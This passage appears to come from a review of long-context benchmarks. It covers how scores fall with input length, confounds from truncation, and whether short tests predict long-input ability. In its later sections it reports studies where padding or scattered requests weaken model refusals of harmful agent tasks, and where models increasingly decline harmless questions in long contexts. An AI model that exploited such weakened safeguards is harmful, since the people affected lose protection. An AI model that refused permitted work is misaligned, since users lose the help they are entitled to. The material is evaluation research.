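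They then average the ability scores within two groups, basic operations and applications. A third score comes from realistic tests that they can't stretch to set lengths. The final ATLAScore is the harmonic mean of the three, which penalises a low score more than an ordinary average does. Scores of 90, 90 and 30 average 70 but have a harmonic mean of 54. The third score is the same whether the range ends at 128K or 1,024K, so the ATLAScore understates how much a model declines.

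Huang and colleagues tested 26 models available by spring 2026. GPT-5.2 ranked fourth on inputs up to 128K and eighth over the full range. Over the full range, its score for learning from examples in the prompt was still 98, but its retrieval score fell from 88 to 47 and its question-answering score from 75 to 31. The overall score was enough to detect GPT-5.2's problem with long inputs, but the separate scores were needed to tell that the main difficulty was finding evidence.

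### Moving the question: the Context Rot Evaluation

Zhang and colleagues designed the Context Rot Evaluation to test reasoning in long contexts while varying position, length and surrounding text separately. The evaluation, which is unrelated to Chroma's report, uses school mathematics problems from GSM8K and multiple-choice science questions from ARC-Challenge. These are easy for the models. With no added text, the five older models among the nine tested solved 92 to 100 per cent of the mathematics problems.

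Each prompt contains one target problem, at the end of the context or in the middle. Filler brings the context to 8,000, 32,000 or 64,000 tokens. The filler is other GSM8K problems with worked solutions, GSM8K problems without solutions, or unrelated prose from Wikipedia and the news. The researchers tested ARC-Challenge only at 8,000 tokens.

When the filler was worked solutions, all nine models solved at least 86 per cent of the mathematics problems at every length if the target was at the end. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy changed when the target moved to the middle of a 64,000-token input (60,000 for DeepSeek-V3.2).

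| Model | Worked solutions | Unanswered problems | Unrelated prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-7B | −94 | −88 | −32 |
| MiMo-v2-Flash | −88 | −94 | +2 |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | −34 | −48 | −14 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0 | −22 | −2 |
| Kimi k2.5 | −6 | −36 | −2 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | −32 | −54 | not reported |
| GLM-5.1 | +2 | −50 | not reported |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −4 | −18 | not reported |
| Kimi-K2.6 | +2 | −34 | not reported |

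Among worked solutions, MiMo-v2-Flash's accuracy fell from 96 per cent to 8, though it had lost only 12 points at 8,000 tokens and 24 at 32,000. DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy didn't change. Three of the four newer models, in the bottom rows, did well among worked solutions, but all four lost accuracy among unanswered problems.

Nine models at three lengths give 27 comparisons for worked-solution filler alone, so some large drops could occur by chance. Zhang and colleagues corrected for this by dividing their significance threshold of 0.01 by 27. Only six drops were then significant, Qwen's at all three lengths and those of MiMo-v2-Flash, MiMo-V2.5-Pro and GLM-4.7-FlashX at 64,000 tokens. The other 21 may still include real effects, because each combination had only 50 items and even a 24-point drop for MiMo-v2-Flash at another length was not significant. Individual results are also imprecise.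 When the researchers repeated one DeepSeek-V3.2 test among unanswered problems with a second random sample, accuracy in the middle was 90 per cent instead of 76. On ARC-Challenge, all nine models did worse in the middle, by 6 to 40 points, but only Qwen's drop was significant.

A simpler explanation for many of these drops is that the model may fail to identify which problem to answer. It would naturally answer a problem at the end of the prompt, but one in the middle of hundreds of similar problems needs to be clearly marked, and Zhang and colleagues don't describe how their prompts mark it. The cue may be weak, but some cue must exist, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro still solved 82 per cent of the middle problems at 64,000 tokens when the surrounding problems were unanswered, which it could not have done by picking a problem at random.

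The errors fit this explanation. For the five older models, 76 per cent of wrong answers to problems in the middle matched the correct answer to one of the filler problems, compared with 22 per cent for problems at the end. With worked solutions at 8,000 tokens, all of Qwen's wrong answers to problems in the middle matched the answer to the last filler problem. When the filler was prose, leaving only one problem in the context, MiMo-v2-Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi k2.5 stayed within 4 points of their end scores at every length.

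Zhang and colleagues also placed a second copy of the target problem at the end of the input. At 8,000 tokens, this brought every model to within 4 points of its normal score with the target at the end. They consider the result consistent with an effect of position, but the copy also marks which problem matters. Repeating the target in the middle, with no copy at the end, raised Kimi k2.5's score from 40 to 92 per cent when the target was surrounded by unanswered problems, perhaps because a repeated problem stands out. It did not improve Qwen's score when the target was surrounded by worked solutions.

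Qwen seems to have a weakness that depends on position. It lost about 30 points at both 32,000 and 64,000 tokens of unrelated prose, where there was only one problem to choose. It is also the smallest model in the set and one of the oldest. For the others, the experiment mostly shows that a model can pick the wrong task from many similar ones. That is a risk for an agent with many old requests in its context, but it is different from losing the ability to do arithmetic. Giving the target problem a unique label, and repeating only that label at the end of the prompt, would help distinguish these two failures.

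### When shortening the input removes the answer

Researchers can also start with a long input and cut it down. If the score falls, the cut may have removed the answer, so the drop doesn't by itself show that the model benefited from the longer context.

Arjmandi (2026), in *Distractor-Aware Truncation*, shortened the same inputs in two ways. One method cut text from the middle regardless of content. The other located the material that determines the answer and cut only from the rest. The main tests were GraphWalks and BABILong, which hides simple facts about people and objects in book text. The table shows the percentage of BABILong questions that four models answered correctly with the full input and with a nominal quarter of it.

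| Model | Full input | A quarter left, middle removed | A quarter left, facts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 6 | 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 16 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72 | 28 | 73 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92 | 31 | 95 |

The same nominal reduction in input length can ruin performance or do no harm, depending on the method. The two smaller models even improved significantly when the cut removed only filler. For GraphWalks, removing the middle left enough links to work out the correct answer in only 26 per cent of cases, and all four models did much worse. When Arjmandi kept the relevant links, no model's performance changed significantly. That fits Chroma's warning about GraphWalks, because unrelated links alone seem to do little harm at the lengths he tested, up to 200,000 tokens.

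A quarter of the BABILong items contain no filler, so the second method had nothing to cut and left those inputs at full length. On the same items, removing the middle lowered Opus 4.7's score on the easiest task from 100 to 40 per cent. Length is unlikely to explain the drop, because the original input was already short. Arjmandi also reports that every fact survived the blind cut in fewer than 1 per cent of cases, but answering a question doesn't usually require every fact, so the answer will have survived more often.

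The benchmarks have this confound too. If an input is too long for a model, both ATLAS and LongBench Pro remove text from the middle of the input. A model with a 256K window would then read about a quarter of a 1,024K input. A buyer can fairly count this against the model, since it can't read the whole input, but the lower score doesn't show that the model's processing gets worse with length. In ATLAS, GLM-4.7 without reasoning has the largest decline between the two ranges, 60.5 per cent. Its predecessor, GLM-4.6, has a window of 198,000 tokens, according to Chen and colleagues. If GLM-4.7 has a similar window, missing text accounts for much of that decline.

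Deployed systems also shorten their contexts. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra explains that models have typically summarised their work when the context window fills up during a long session, and introduces a new way for OpenAI's coding agent to preserve and retrieve context. Testers of such a system have to check whether the needed information survived before they can attribute a wrong answer to the model.

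### Scores in late 2026

The best models now score much higher on retrieval than models did in 2025 and early 2026. The programmer Simon Willison reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scores 100 per cent on OpenAI's eight-needle benchmark at 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3 per cent at 512,000 to 1 million. The ATLAS retrieval scores for GPT-5.2, also with eight needles, are much lower, but the scales may differ. Huang and colleagues accept only exact matches, while the official MRCR metric, which Arjmandi also uses, gives partial credit for similar text. Scores this close to 100 leave the benchmark little room to show further progress or separate the strongest models.

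Models still have room to improve on graph tasks. Agentpedia, a website about AI models, gives GraphWalks scores for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 from the company's June 2026 system card. On breadth-first search, the model scored 91.1 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at 1 million, compared with 85.9 and 68.1 for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. On the task of finding a node's parents, Mythos 5 scored 97.5 at 1 million tokens. Length alone cannot explain the 18-point gap between the two tasks at 1 million tokens. Finding parents takes one pass over the list, whereas each step of a breadth-first search depends on the one before.

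## Do scores on short tests predict ability on long inputs?

Forecasting long-input scores from short ones would save developers a lot of money, but such forecasts can be badly wrong. *100-LongBench* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) compares RULER results for two older models, Yi-34B and Phi-3-medium. Both scored 93.3 at 4,000 tokens, but at 128,000 tokens Yi-34B scored 77.3 and Phi-3-medium scored 46.1.

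One pair of models shows only that scores on short tests can fail to predict ability on long inputs. Measuring how well they usually predict it requires a larger set of models, and the result depends on how those models differ from each other.

### Twenty-six variants of one model

Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation*, trained 26 models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on the same 140 billion tokens. They then extended each model's context window with the same 10 billion tokens of training on 64,000-token inputs. The models differed mainly in four design choices:

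- how the model rescales its internal values, and in particular whether it rescales queries and keys before comparing them (QK norm)
- whether groups of attention heads share their keys and values
- whether three of every four layers see only the most recent 4,096 tokens (a sliding window)
- whether the window before extension is 4,096 or 8,192 tokens

These choices can make training more stable or the model cheaper to run, and each appears in at least one of the Llama, Qwen and Olmo families. Most do little harm to long-context ability on their own, but they can do a lot in combination. Adding sliding windows lowered the score by 1.1 points in a model whose attention heads had separate keys and values, and by about 9 points on average in models whose heads shared them. On HELMET, the suite of realistic long-context tasks, scores at 32,000 tokens ranged from 29.9 to 56.4.

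Short tests gave little warning of these differences. The researchers measured how well each short score predicted the later HELMET score with R², the share of the variation that a fitted straight line explains:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the line) / (sum of squared errors when guessing the average every time)

An R² of 1 means a perfect forecast, and an R² of 0 means the forecast is no better than guessing the average. Between those values, the typical error falls by a smaller fraction than R², because it is proportional to √(1 − R²). The 26 HELMET scores have a standard deviation of 6.36 points, so an R² of 0.32 leaves a typical error of 6.36 × √0.68, or 5.2 points.

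| Basis of the forecast | R² | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None (guess the average) | 0 | 6.4 |
| Average of 16 short benchmarks | 0.17 | 5.8 |
| Training loss before extension | 0.29 | 5.4 |
| HELMET at 8,000 tokens, before extension | 0.32 | 5.2 |
| Number of harmful design choices | 0.67 | 3.7 |
| HELMET at 8,000 tokens, after extension | 0.89 | 2.1 |

How many of the four harmful choices a model contained predicted its ability on long inputs better than any short test run before extension. The researchers fitted that count to the same 26 models, but its R² was still 0.61 when they predicted each model's result from the other 25.

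Comparing the last row, calculated from the scores in the paper's appendix, with the others shows that the same benchmark at the same length was a poor predictor before extension and a very good one afterwards. Most of the forecasting failure therefore comes from the extra training in between, which helped some designs much more than others. A developer choosing a design has to forecast the effect of that training, but somebody testing a finished model does not.

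Even after extension, shorter tests were worse predictors of scores on long inputs. On RULER, the appendix scores give an R² of about 0.82 between results at 8,000 and 32,000 tokens, but only about 0.55 between results at 4,000 and 32,000. These figures exclude one model whose RULER scores duplicate another's. At 4,000 tokens most models scored close to 80, while scores at 32,000 ranged from about 44 to 68.

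The low values before extension also have a statistical cause. The models had the same training data and were nearly the same size, so their short scores were close together and much of the difference between them was due to chance. Between pairs of runs that differed only in their random starting values, short benchmark scores and the early HELMET scores varied by up to 58 per cent of the full range across the 26 models. A score this noisy cannot predict anything well, even if the ability it measures matters for long inputs.

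A trial run of the extension itself did work. Bertsch and colleagues extended two designs at several points in a longer training run and found a consistent gap between them, especially from 140 billion tokens onwards. So a developer can compare designs early, but only by training and testing them on long inputs.

### Why average loss can hide long-range failure

Training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave each actual next token, averaged over all tokens. If nearby text is enough to predict most tokens, the few that depend on distant text hardly affect the average.

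Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Short-Context Dominance*, measured how much nearby text a model needs to predict the next token. They showed a model the last 32 tokens of a passage and gradually revealed more, until its top choice was the correct next token and led the second choice by at least 20 percentage points in probability. In sequences of 1,000 to 7,000 tokens from long documents, 75 to 80 per cent of predictions needed no more than the last 96 tokens. The documents included government reports, meeting transcripts and book chapters, which researchers often use to test long-context ability.

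These figures cover only tokens that the model predicted correctly and confidently with the full text. If models fail more often on tokens that depend on distant text, the true share of short-range tokens is lower. More predictions needed a longer context under a stricter comparison, in which the model's whole list of probabilities had to stay close to the one it produced with the full text.

Two models can have nearly the same average loss even if one usually predicts tokens that depend on distant text and the other usually misses them. Suppose one token in 100 depends on distant text, and both models have an average loss of 2.0 on the other 99. If Model A gives the distant-text token a probability of 0.9 and Model B gives it 0.1, their losses on that token are 0.11 and 2.30. Their overall losses are 1.98 and 2.00, a difference of about 1 per cent.

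Averaging the loss over longer text does not solve the problem. In the study by Bertsch and colleagues, training loss during the extension stage, on 64,000-token inputs, had an R² of only 0.06 with the later HELMET score. LongPPL, which counts only the tokens that need distant text, tracked HELMET closely, but it also requires long inputs.

### From small variants to finished models

Some of this evidence should carry over to larger training runs. Bertsch and colleagues continued training two of their designs to 2 trillion tokens, and the gap in long-context scores remained. They also tried a longer extension stage for three designs, and the worst design still scored lower after 50 billion tokens of extension than the Llama 3 design did after 1 billion.

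The R² values probably don't carry over to finished frontier models. Those models differ in size, data and later training, and these differences can raise short and long scores together, so a set of both weak and strong models will show a higher correlation than 26 nearly identical models. The finding that models with almost equal short scores can differ greatly on long inputs does carry over. The 26 models also weren't trained as assistants, so they provide no evidence about refusals or other conduct.

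Older finished models show a stronger but still loose relationship. *HELMET* (Yen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gives average scores at 8,000 and 128,000 tokens for 22 models, all with advertised windows of at least 128,000 tokens. The scores at the two lengths have a correlation of 0.63 (R² = 0.40). Using the 8,000-token scores to predict the 128,000-token scores would reduce the typical error from 11.8 points, the standard deviation of the 128,000-token scores, to 9.2. GPT-4 fell from first place at 8,000 tokens, with a score of 66.0, to 14th at 128,000, with 39.2, while the open model ProLong rose from 16th to eighth.

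In their comparison of 46 models on LongBench Pro, Chen and colleagues also found that some models with larger advertised windows did no better than models with smaller ones. They conclude that extending the length a model can actually use improves long-context scores far more than making the model several times larger. This fits the idea that long-context ability is partly separate from general ability, though finished models differ in too many ways to isolate the cause.

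Scores on long inputs predict performance on even longer ones better than scores on short tests do. Huang and colleagues examined whether running ATLAS only at 128,000 tokens could replace running it at the full set of lengths up to 1 million. The single-length run used 14.5 per cent of the tokens, and its ranking of 26 models had a Spearman correlation of 0.977 with the full ranking (1 means the two orders are identical). Twenty-one models moved by at most one place.

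The two rankings agree partly because both include the results at 128,000 tokens and the same set of realistic tests. The models also range from very weak to very strong, which makes a high rank correlation easier to achieve. The correlation gives little indication of how far a particular model's score will fall. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 8.5 per cent lower on the full range of lengths than on lengths up to 128,000 tokens, while the average drop was 24.3 per cent. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 scored almost the same on the shorter range, at 73.7 and 73.4, but 58.2 and 63.2 on the full range.

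A buyer could therefore use a ranking at 128,000 tokens to exclude weak models, but it would not be enough to choose between two leading models for million-token work or to guarantee a minimum score. Even this ranking uses inputs far longer than those in a short test.

### Simple probes can predict long benchmarks, but the probes are long too

Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) report some of the highest correlations in this field in *A Decomposition Perspective to Long-context Reasoning for LLMs*. They divided long-context reasoning into five skills and built an artificial test, or probe, for each. A program scatters labelled questions through unrelated documents, and the model has to find the right labels, answer the questions there and sometimes combine the answers. The researchers compared probe scores with average scores on three more realistic benchmarks, Loogle, LongBench-v2 and Loong,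 across 11 open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters.

| Probe | Spearman correlation with the realistic average |
|---|---|
| Find a labelled question and answer it | 0.95 |
| Ignore similar or conflicting labels | 0.94 |
| Calculate with several answers | 0.94 |
| Combine information from several places | 0.91 |
| Apply logical conditions to documents | 0.77 |
| GSM-Infinite (existing benchmark) | 0.70 |
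| OOLONG, artificial part (existing benchmark) | 0.17 |

This is compatible with the weak forecasts from short tests, because Xiao and colleagues ran all the evaluations, including the probes, with contexts of up to 128,000 tokens. Their results show that a simple task can stand in for a more complicated one when both use long inputs, but not that a 2,000-token version of the probe would have worked.

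The choice of models also makes a high correlation more likely. Judging by their names, all are Alibaba Qwen models or DeepSeek models built on Qwen. Their scores on the simplest probe ranged from 5 to 74 per cent, so differences in general ability alone could put them in much the same order on many tests. With 11 models, the 95 per cent confidence interval for a correlation of 0.95 is roughly 0.8 to 0.99. The correlation could be lower among models with different designs, since design was the difference between the 26 models that Bertsch and colleagues trained.

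The original 2024 HELMET paper reached a less favourable conclusion about simple tests. Yen and colleagues compared synthetic and realistic tasks across 35 models, all at 128,000 tokens. The standard needle-in-a-haystack test had an average rank correlation of 0.68 with the realistic categories, RULER had 0.75, and no synthetic task averaged more than 0.8. Input length cannot explain these results, because it was the same for the synthetic and realistic tasks.

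One reason the needle test predicted poorly is that most models scored close to either 100 or zero, leaving few differences to compare. Harder versions with misleading needles spread the models out and predicted better. The simplest probe from Xiao and colleagues has a similar advantage because it requires the model to answer the question it finds, which Qwen2.5-32B managed only 37 per cent of the time. The two studies are therefore easier to reconcile than they appear from their headline numbers, since a synthetic test can be useful if it is hard enough to separate the models and shares the demands of the real task.

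Even at the same input length, scores on one kind of task leave much of the variation in scores on another unexplained. In ATLAS at 128,000 tokens, Huang and colleagues found an R² of 0.61 between scores on basic operations, such as retrieval, and scores on applications, such as question answering and code. Kimi-K2.6 ranked 18th on basic operations and sixth on applications. Predicting performance on a long coding task from a short retrieval test therefore requires accounting for changes in both task and length.

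Xiao and colleagues provide some evidence that skills learned on shorter inputs carry over to longer ones. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on about 4,000 examples of their artificial tasks, with inputs of at most 24,000 tokens. Its average score on six benchmarks, with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, rose from 46.3 to 54.0 per cent. This result concerns training rather than testing, and some benchmark items were short enough to fall within the training lengths. Still, the improvement would be hard to explain if ability on long inputs had nothing in common with ability on shorter ones.

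### Checking whether outputs stay consistent

Another kind of short test measures how much a model's predictions change when the context is slightly shortened, regardless of whether they are correct. In *Long-Short Alignment for Effective Long-Context Modeling in LLMs*, Du, Huang and colleagues (2025) developed the idea from two toy tasks. They trained small transformers on strings of up to ten zeros and ones, then tested them on strings of up to 50. With a suitable treatment of position, the models could still predict the average of the digits, which always lies between 0 and 1, but not the length of the string, because the correct answers were outside the range seen in training.

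For language models, the researchers take a passage and keep only its final part, at two different lengths. Both lengths are between half the model's training length and the full training length. The model predicts the next token from each version, which gives two sets of probabilities, p and q. The measure, called long-short misalignment, is the average over many passages and pairs of lengths of:

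−Σ q log p − Σ p log q

The sums run over every token in the vocabulary. A large value means the model assigns some tokens low probability in one version and high probability in the other. Since both versions end in the same text and overlap heavily, the predictions should usually be similar.

Across seven models, this measure correlated at −0.85 with scores on LongBench-E, a set of long-context tasks, so models with more consistent outputs tended to score higher. Training loss correlated at only −0.55, which gives an R² of 0.30, almost exactly what Bertsch and colleagues found for training loss in their 26 models.

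This is the most promising result for short tests, because the measure needs no input longer than the training length. But it comes from only seven models, and with so few, a 95 per cent confidence interval for a correlation of that size runs from about 0.3 to 0.98. The models are also old, including GPT-J and Llama 2, and many were trained on windows of only a few thousand tokens. For a model trained on million-token inputs, the same procedure would use inputs of 500,000 tokens or more, so the test would no longer be short.

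The formula also mixes consistency with confidence. If p and q are identical, its value is twice the entropy of the prediction, which measures how widely the model spreads its probabilities. So a perfectly consistent but uncertain model can score worse than a confident one whose outputs vary slightly. Du and colleagues do not claim that the correlation is causal, but adding the measure to the training objective improved long-context performance in their experiments.

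### Separating base ability from the loss due to length

A long-context score combines how good a model is at a task with how much it loses as the input grows. In 100-LongBench, Yang and colleagues try to separate the two. They build inputs of a chosen length by mixing the relevant article with others of a similar kind, and they remove questions that a model can answer without the text. A model's base ability is its average score at 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 tokens. For a longer input of length l, their LongScore is:

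LongScore(l) = (score at l − base ability) / base ability

A LongScore of −0.25 means that the model has lost a quarter of its base score. Averaging over lengths from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens reverses the order of two of the models they tested:

| Model | Base ability | Average score on longer inputs | Average LongScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.1 | 40.7 | −31% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 44.0 | 36.3 | −17% |

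Qwen's average score falls from 59.1 on short inputs to 40.7 on longer ones, a relative change of (40.7 − 59.1) / 59.1 = −0.31. Llama loses only about a sixth of its short-input score, but it started much lower, so its average on longer inputs is still below Qwen's. The usual ranking, which uses that average, therefore puts Qwen first, while LongScore uses the relative change and puts Llama first.

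The choice of ranking depends on the decision. Qwen gives better answers to a customer whose documents are spread evenly over these lengths, but LongScore is more useful to a developer who wants to know which model handles added length better. The difference also matters when extrapolating to longer inputs. At 256,000 tokens, Qwen had lost at least 96 per cent of its base score on all eight tasks, while Llama still kept about half or more of its base score on three of them.

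Yang and colleagues point out that the four models in their main comparison rank in the same order on base ability and on the ordinary long-input average. They treat this as a defect of the average, because being good at short tasks raises a model's score. The matching order also suggests that scores on short tests can predict how models rank on moderately long inputs, but the evidence is weak because there are only four models and they differ greatly in strength.

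The researchers acknowledge that LongScore becomes unstable when base ability is low. A model that goes from 4 to 5 points gains 25 per cent, possibly from one lucky answer. Percentages and points can also rank losses differently. A model that falls from 90 to 72 loses 18 points, or 20 per cent, while one that falls from 30 to 21 loses only 9 points, but 30 per cent. Reporting the base and long scores next to the ratio lets readers tell these cases apart.

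The correction cannot replace long tests, because the formula needs the score at length l. Short tests supply only the base ability, which was the same for Yi-34B and Phi-3-medium.

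## Do refusals measured on short prompts hold inside long inputs?

Refusal rates are harder to extrapolate to long inputs than ability scores because they depend on both the model's conduct and its ability. A model that has lost track of a request may refuse it, attempt it badly or write something irrelevant. A grader who counts only refusals can mistake the refusal for good conduct and the other two responses for harmful compliance.

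### Adding text around a fixed request

Researchers can use padding to test refusals, just as they use it to test ability. They take a harmful request whose refusal rate without padding is known, then vary the length, type and position of the text around it. They also need to test harmless requests with the same padding, because if the model starts refusing or failing those too, the change in its behaviour is not specific to harmful requests.

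*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) provides suitable requests. It has 110 basic tasks for an agent with simulated tools, such as web search and email, and each harmful task has a harmless counterpart on the same topic. For example, one harmful task is to order a forged passport, and its counterpart is to report a lost passport to a consulate. A checklist gives partial credit for completed steps, and a separate judge model classifies whether the agent refused.

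The benchmark scores completion as well as refusal because some attacks that stop a model from refusing also make it less competent. An agent that agrees to commit fraud but emails the wrong person has not refused, but it has done little damage. The tasks are short: a full run of the 264 public test tasks uses 0.5 to 1.5 million tokens, an average of roughly 2,000 to 6,000 per task.

Refusals in chat may not carry over to agent work, even when inputs are short. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports a violation rate of zero for harmful requests in chat and 30 per cent for AgentHarm. Comparing short chat prompts with long agent runs would mix the effect of length with the effect of tools. Padding the AgentHarm tasks avoids this, because the model has tools in both the original and padded versions.

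### Refusal rates with up to 200,000 tokens of padding

Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues ran this experiment in *When Refusals Fail* (2025) on GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Grok 4 Fast. They added up to 200,000 tokens of padding (150,000 for GPT-5), while an earlier long-context safety benchmark they cite has inputs of only several thousand tokens. They used four kinds of padding: random tokens, fiction unrelated to the task, encyclopedia and textbook passages on related topics, and other AgentHarm tasks that the model was told to ignore.

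They chose the easiest version of each task, with detailed instructions and a hint about which tool to call first. All four models could solve these tasks without padding, so a later failure was unlikely to come from the task itself. The table shows the results when random tokens followed the task.

| Model | Refusal rate on harmful tasks | Score on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | rose from about 5% to about 40% | fell from 80% to 40% |
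| Grok 4 Fast | fell from about 80% to about 10% or about 40% | fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | dipped slightly, then jumped near the limit of its window | fell by 10 points |
| GPT-5 | stayed very high | not tested with more than 10,000 tokens of padding |

The paper is inconsistent about Grok's final refusal rate. According to the abstract, the rate fell from about 80 to about 10 per cent at 200,000 tokens, but the results section describes it as "half as high", which would be about 40 per cent. The rate fell in both versions, but neither figure is safe to quote alone.

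Under either version, Grok refused less often in a long context, but it could also hardly complete anything. Its score on harmless tasks had fallen to zero, and its score on harmful ones had dropped severely. The fall in refusals therefore may not mean that Grok became more dangerous, even if its refusal rate fell to 40 per cent and the share of harmful tasks it didn't refuse tripled, from 20 to 60 per cent.

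The more worrying range is between 5,000 and 50,000 tokens, where Grok had begun to refuse less often but its ability had not yet collapsed. In this range, its score on harmful tasks stayed close to its score without padding. The score should have risen if refusing less had led Grok to complete more harmful tasks.

For GPT-4.1-nano, refusal and ability can be roughly separated. Ignoring partial credit for tasks that the model abandons, the score on harmful tasks is:

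harm score = (1 − refusal rate) × average score on the tasks it attempts

Refusals rose from 5 to 40 per cent, so the share of tasks the model attempted fell from 95 to 60 per cent, or to 0.63 of its earlier level. Its score on harmless tasks halved. If its performance on the harmful tasks it attempted also halved, the harm score should fall to 0.63 × 0.5, or about 0.32 of its earlier level. Hadeliya and colleagues report a threefold drop, which is nearly the same. The rise in refusals therefore explains less of the drop than the general decline in performance does, although that decline may include some refusals of harmless tasks.

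GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose at shorter input lengths but was lower at 800,000 tokens than at 200,000, while the model's ability declined further. A developer who extrapolated from the shorter lengths would have predicted a higher refusal rate at 800,000 tokens.

Of the four models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 showed the worrying combination of fewer refusals and a higher score on harmful tasks. This happened with up to 50,000 tokens of padding, and the effect was small. GPT-5 is the most reassuring case because it still refused at 150,000 tokens. But the experiment included no harmless tasks at that length, so it cannot show whether GPT-5 was still distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

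### How far the padding results apply

These refusal rates come from tests that placed random tokens after the task, unlike most real use. A page of meaningless text may confuse a model or lead it to treat the prompt as suspicious in a way that a code base would not. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals.

The kind of padding affected task performance. GPT-4.1-nano did best on harmful tasks when the padding was unrelated fiction, followed in order by related articles, random tokens and other tasks. This fits the finding from tests of ability that similar, competing material harms performance more than unrelated text. The performance of both GPT-4.1-nano and Grok also fell more slowly when the padding came before the task, as it would when a user makes a new request late in a session. None of the padding consisted of code or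 tool logs, which fill many agents' contexts. The content of a context can also weaken refusals more directly, as Anil and colleagues found in 2024 when they included many examples.

The easiest subset contains only 44 of the researchers' 176 tasks, so a refusal rate of 40 per cent on it has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Repeated runs reduce run-to-run noise, but they don't add new kinds of request. The rise from 5 to 40 per cent is too large to be chance, but DeepSeek's slight dip could be.

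Refusal rates without padding also depend on the test set-up. Hadeliya and colleagues found that Grok 4 Fast refused about 80 per cent of unpadded tasks. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reports answer rates of 8 and 10 per cent on AgentHarm, which suggests a refusal rate closer to 90. xAI also found that putting its refusal policy in the system prompt greatly reduced harmful answers. Hadeliya and colleagues reached the models through outside services, whose own filters may have affected the results. They also used a stricter judge for GPT-5, because the standard one missed refusals in which the model offered a harmless alternative.

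Some refusals came only after the agent had called one or more tools, and for Grok these delayed refusals became relatively more common as the context grew. Both kinds count equally in the overall refusal rate, but with a delayed refusal the agent may have gathered the requested information before refusing.

### Models also decline harmless questions in long contexts

If refusals rise with length, the model has not necessarily become more cautious about harm. *When Refusals Fail* leaves this open for GPT-4.1-nano, but *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) includes a test in which harm is not the issue. Each question contains a false assumption, and the correct response is to point it out. As the context grew, models increasingly declined to answer:

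| Model | 2,000 tokens | 16,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 | 512,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 0% | 14% | 70% | 90% | – | – |
| Gemini Flash | 0.4% | 0% | 0.4% | 4% | 35% | 25% |

Claude Sonnet 5, a larger model, declined 79 per cent of these questions at 512,000 tokens. The models did not accept the false assumption more often, so a test of sycophancy alone would show no change. A model that declines most questions would also seem to have become safer on a test that only counted refusals of harmful requests.

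To detect this, testers need refusal and completion rates for both harmful and harmless tasks at each length. Suppose two models each refuse 40 per cent of harmful tasks at 100,000 tokens. The first refuses 2 per cent of harmless tasks and completes 90 per cent of what it attempts, so it completes 54 per cent of the harmful tasks. The second refuses 38 per cent of harmless tasks and completes 10 per cent of what it attempts, so it completes 6 per cent of the harmful ones. Although both refuse harmful tasks equally often, the first completes nine times as many of them. It still distinguishes harmful tasks from harmless ones, while the second barely does and is of little use for either.

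### Stated requests and inferred aims

Most tests of refusal state the harmful request openly. In a long context, a harmful aim may become clear only when the model connects several passages. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, compared the two situations. They took 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, an older safety benchmark, and placed each in the context either as a complete sentence or as scattered pieces, none of which stated the whole aim. The same neutral question always followed. They tested 15 models with no added text and with book passages extending the context to 16,000 and 64,000 tokens.

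The table shows the share of responses that another model judged not to have fully achieved the harmful aim, for six of the models and for the average of all 15. This share isn't a refusal rate, because it includes partial answers and answers that miss the point as well as refusals. The figures for inferred aims are averages over three ways of dividing the request.

| Model | Stated, no filler | Stated, 64,000 tokens | Inferred, no filler | Inferred, 64,000 tokens |
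|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 85% | 78% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 75% | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 81% | 52% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 100% | 98% | 91% | 40% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 55% | 27% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 91% | 8% | 22% |
| Average of 15 models | 100% | 95% | 55% | 42% |

Safe behaviour mostly held when the request was stated openly. Eleven of the 15 models remained at 96 per cent or above at 64,000 tokens, and more than half of the failures at that length came from Gemini 3 Flash. That model had a perfect score without filler but failed 45 times in 100 with it, so relying on the average would be misleading.

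When models had to infer the aim, most of the drop was not caused by length. Without any filler, their average score was already 45 points lower than for stated requests, and adding 64,000 tokens of text lowered it by another 13. A short test that required the model to infer the aim would therefore have revealed most of the problem, but short tests with stated requests could not, because all 15 models scored 100 per cent on them.

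Even the short tests with inferred aims did not reliably predict results on the longer ones. GPT-oss-120b scored best of all 15 models without filler but came ninth at 64,000 tokens. Three models scored higher in the long context than in the short one: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-Next and, by less than a point, GPT-4o-mini. Part of Gemini 2.5 Flash's apparent gain may reflect lost ability, because an answer that misses some of the pieces counts as safe.

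To check whether models could still work out the aim, Fu and colleagues divided harmless requests in the same way. GPT-oss-20b, a smaller relative of GPT-oss-120b, correctly inferred 95 to 100 per cent of the harmless aims at every length. When it had to infer a harmful aim, its rate of safe responses fell from 89 per cent without filler to 48 per cent at 64,000 tokens, averaged over the three ways of dividing the request. So the model could probably combine the pieces in most cases but often didn't refuse when the result was harmful.

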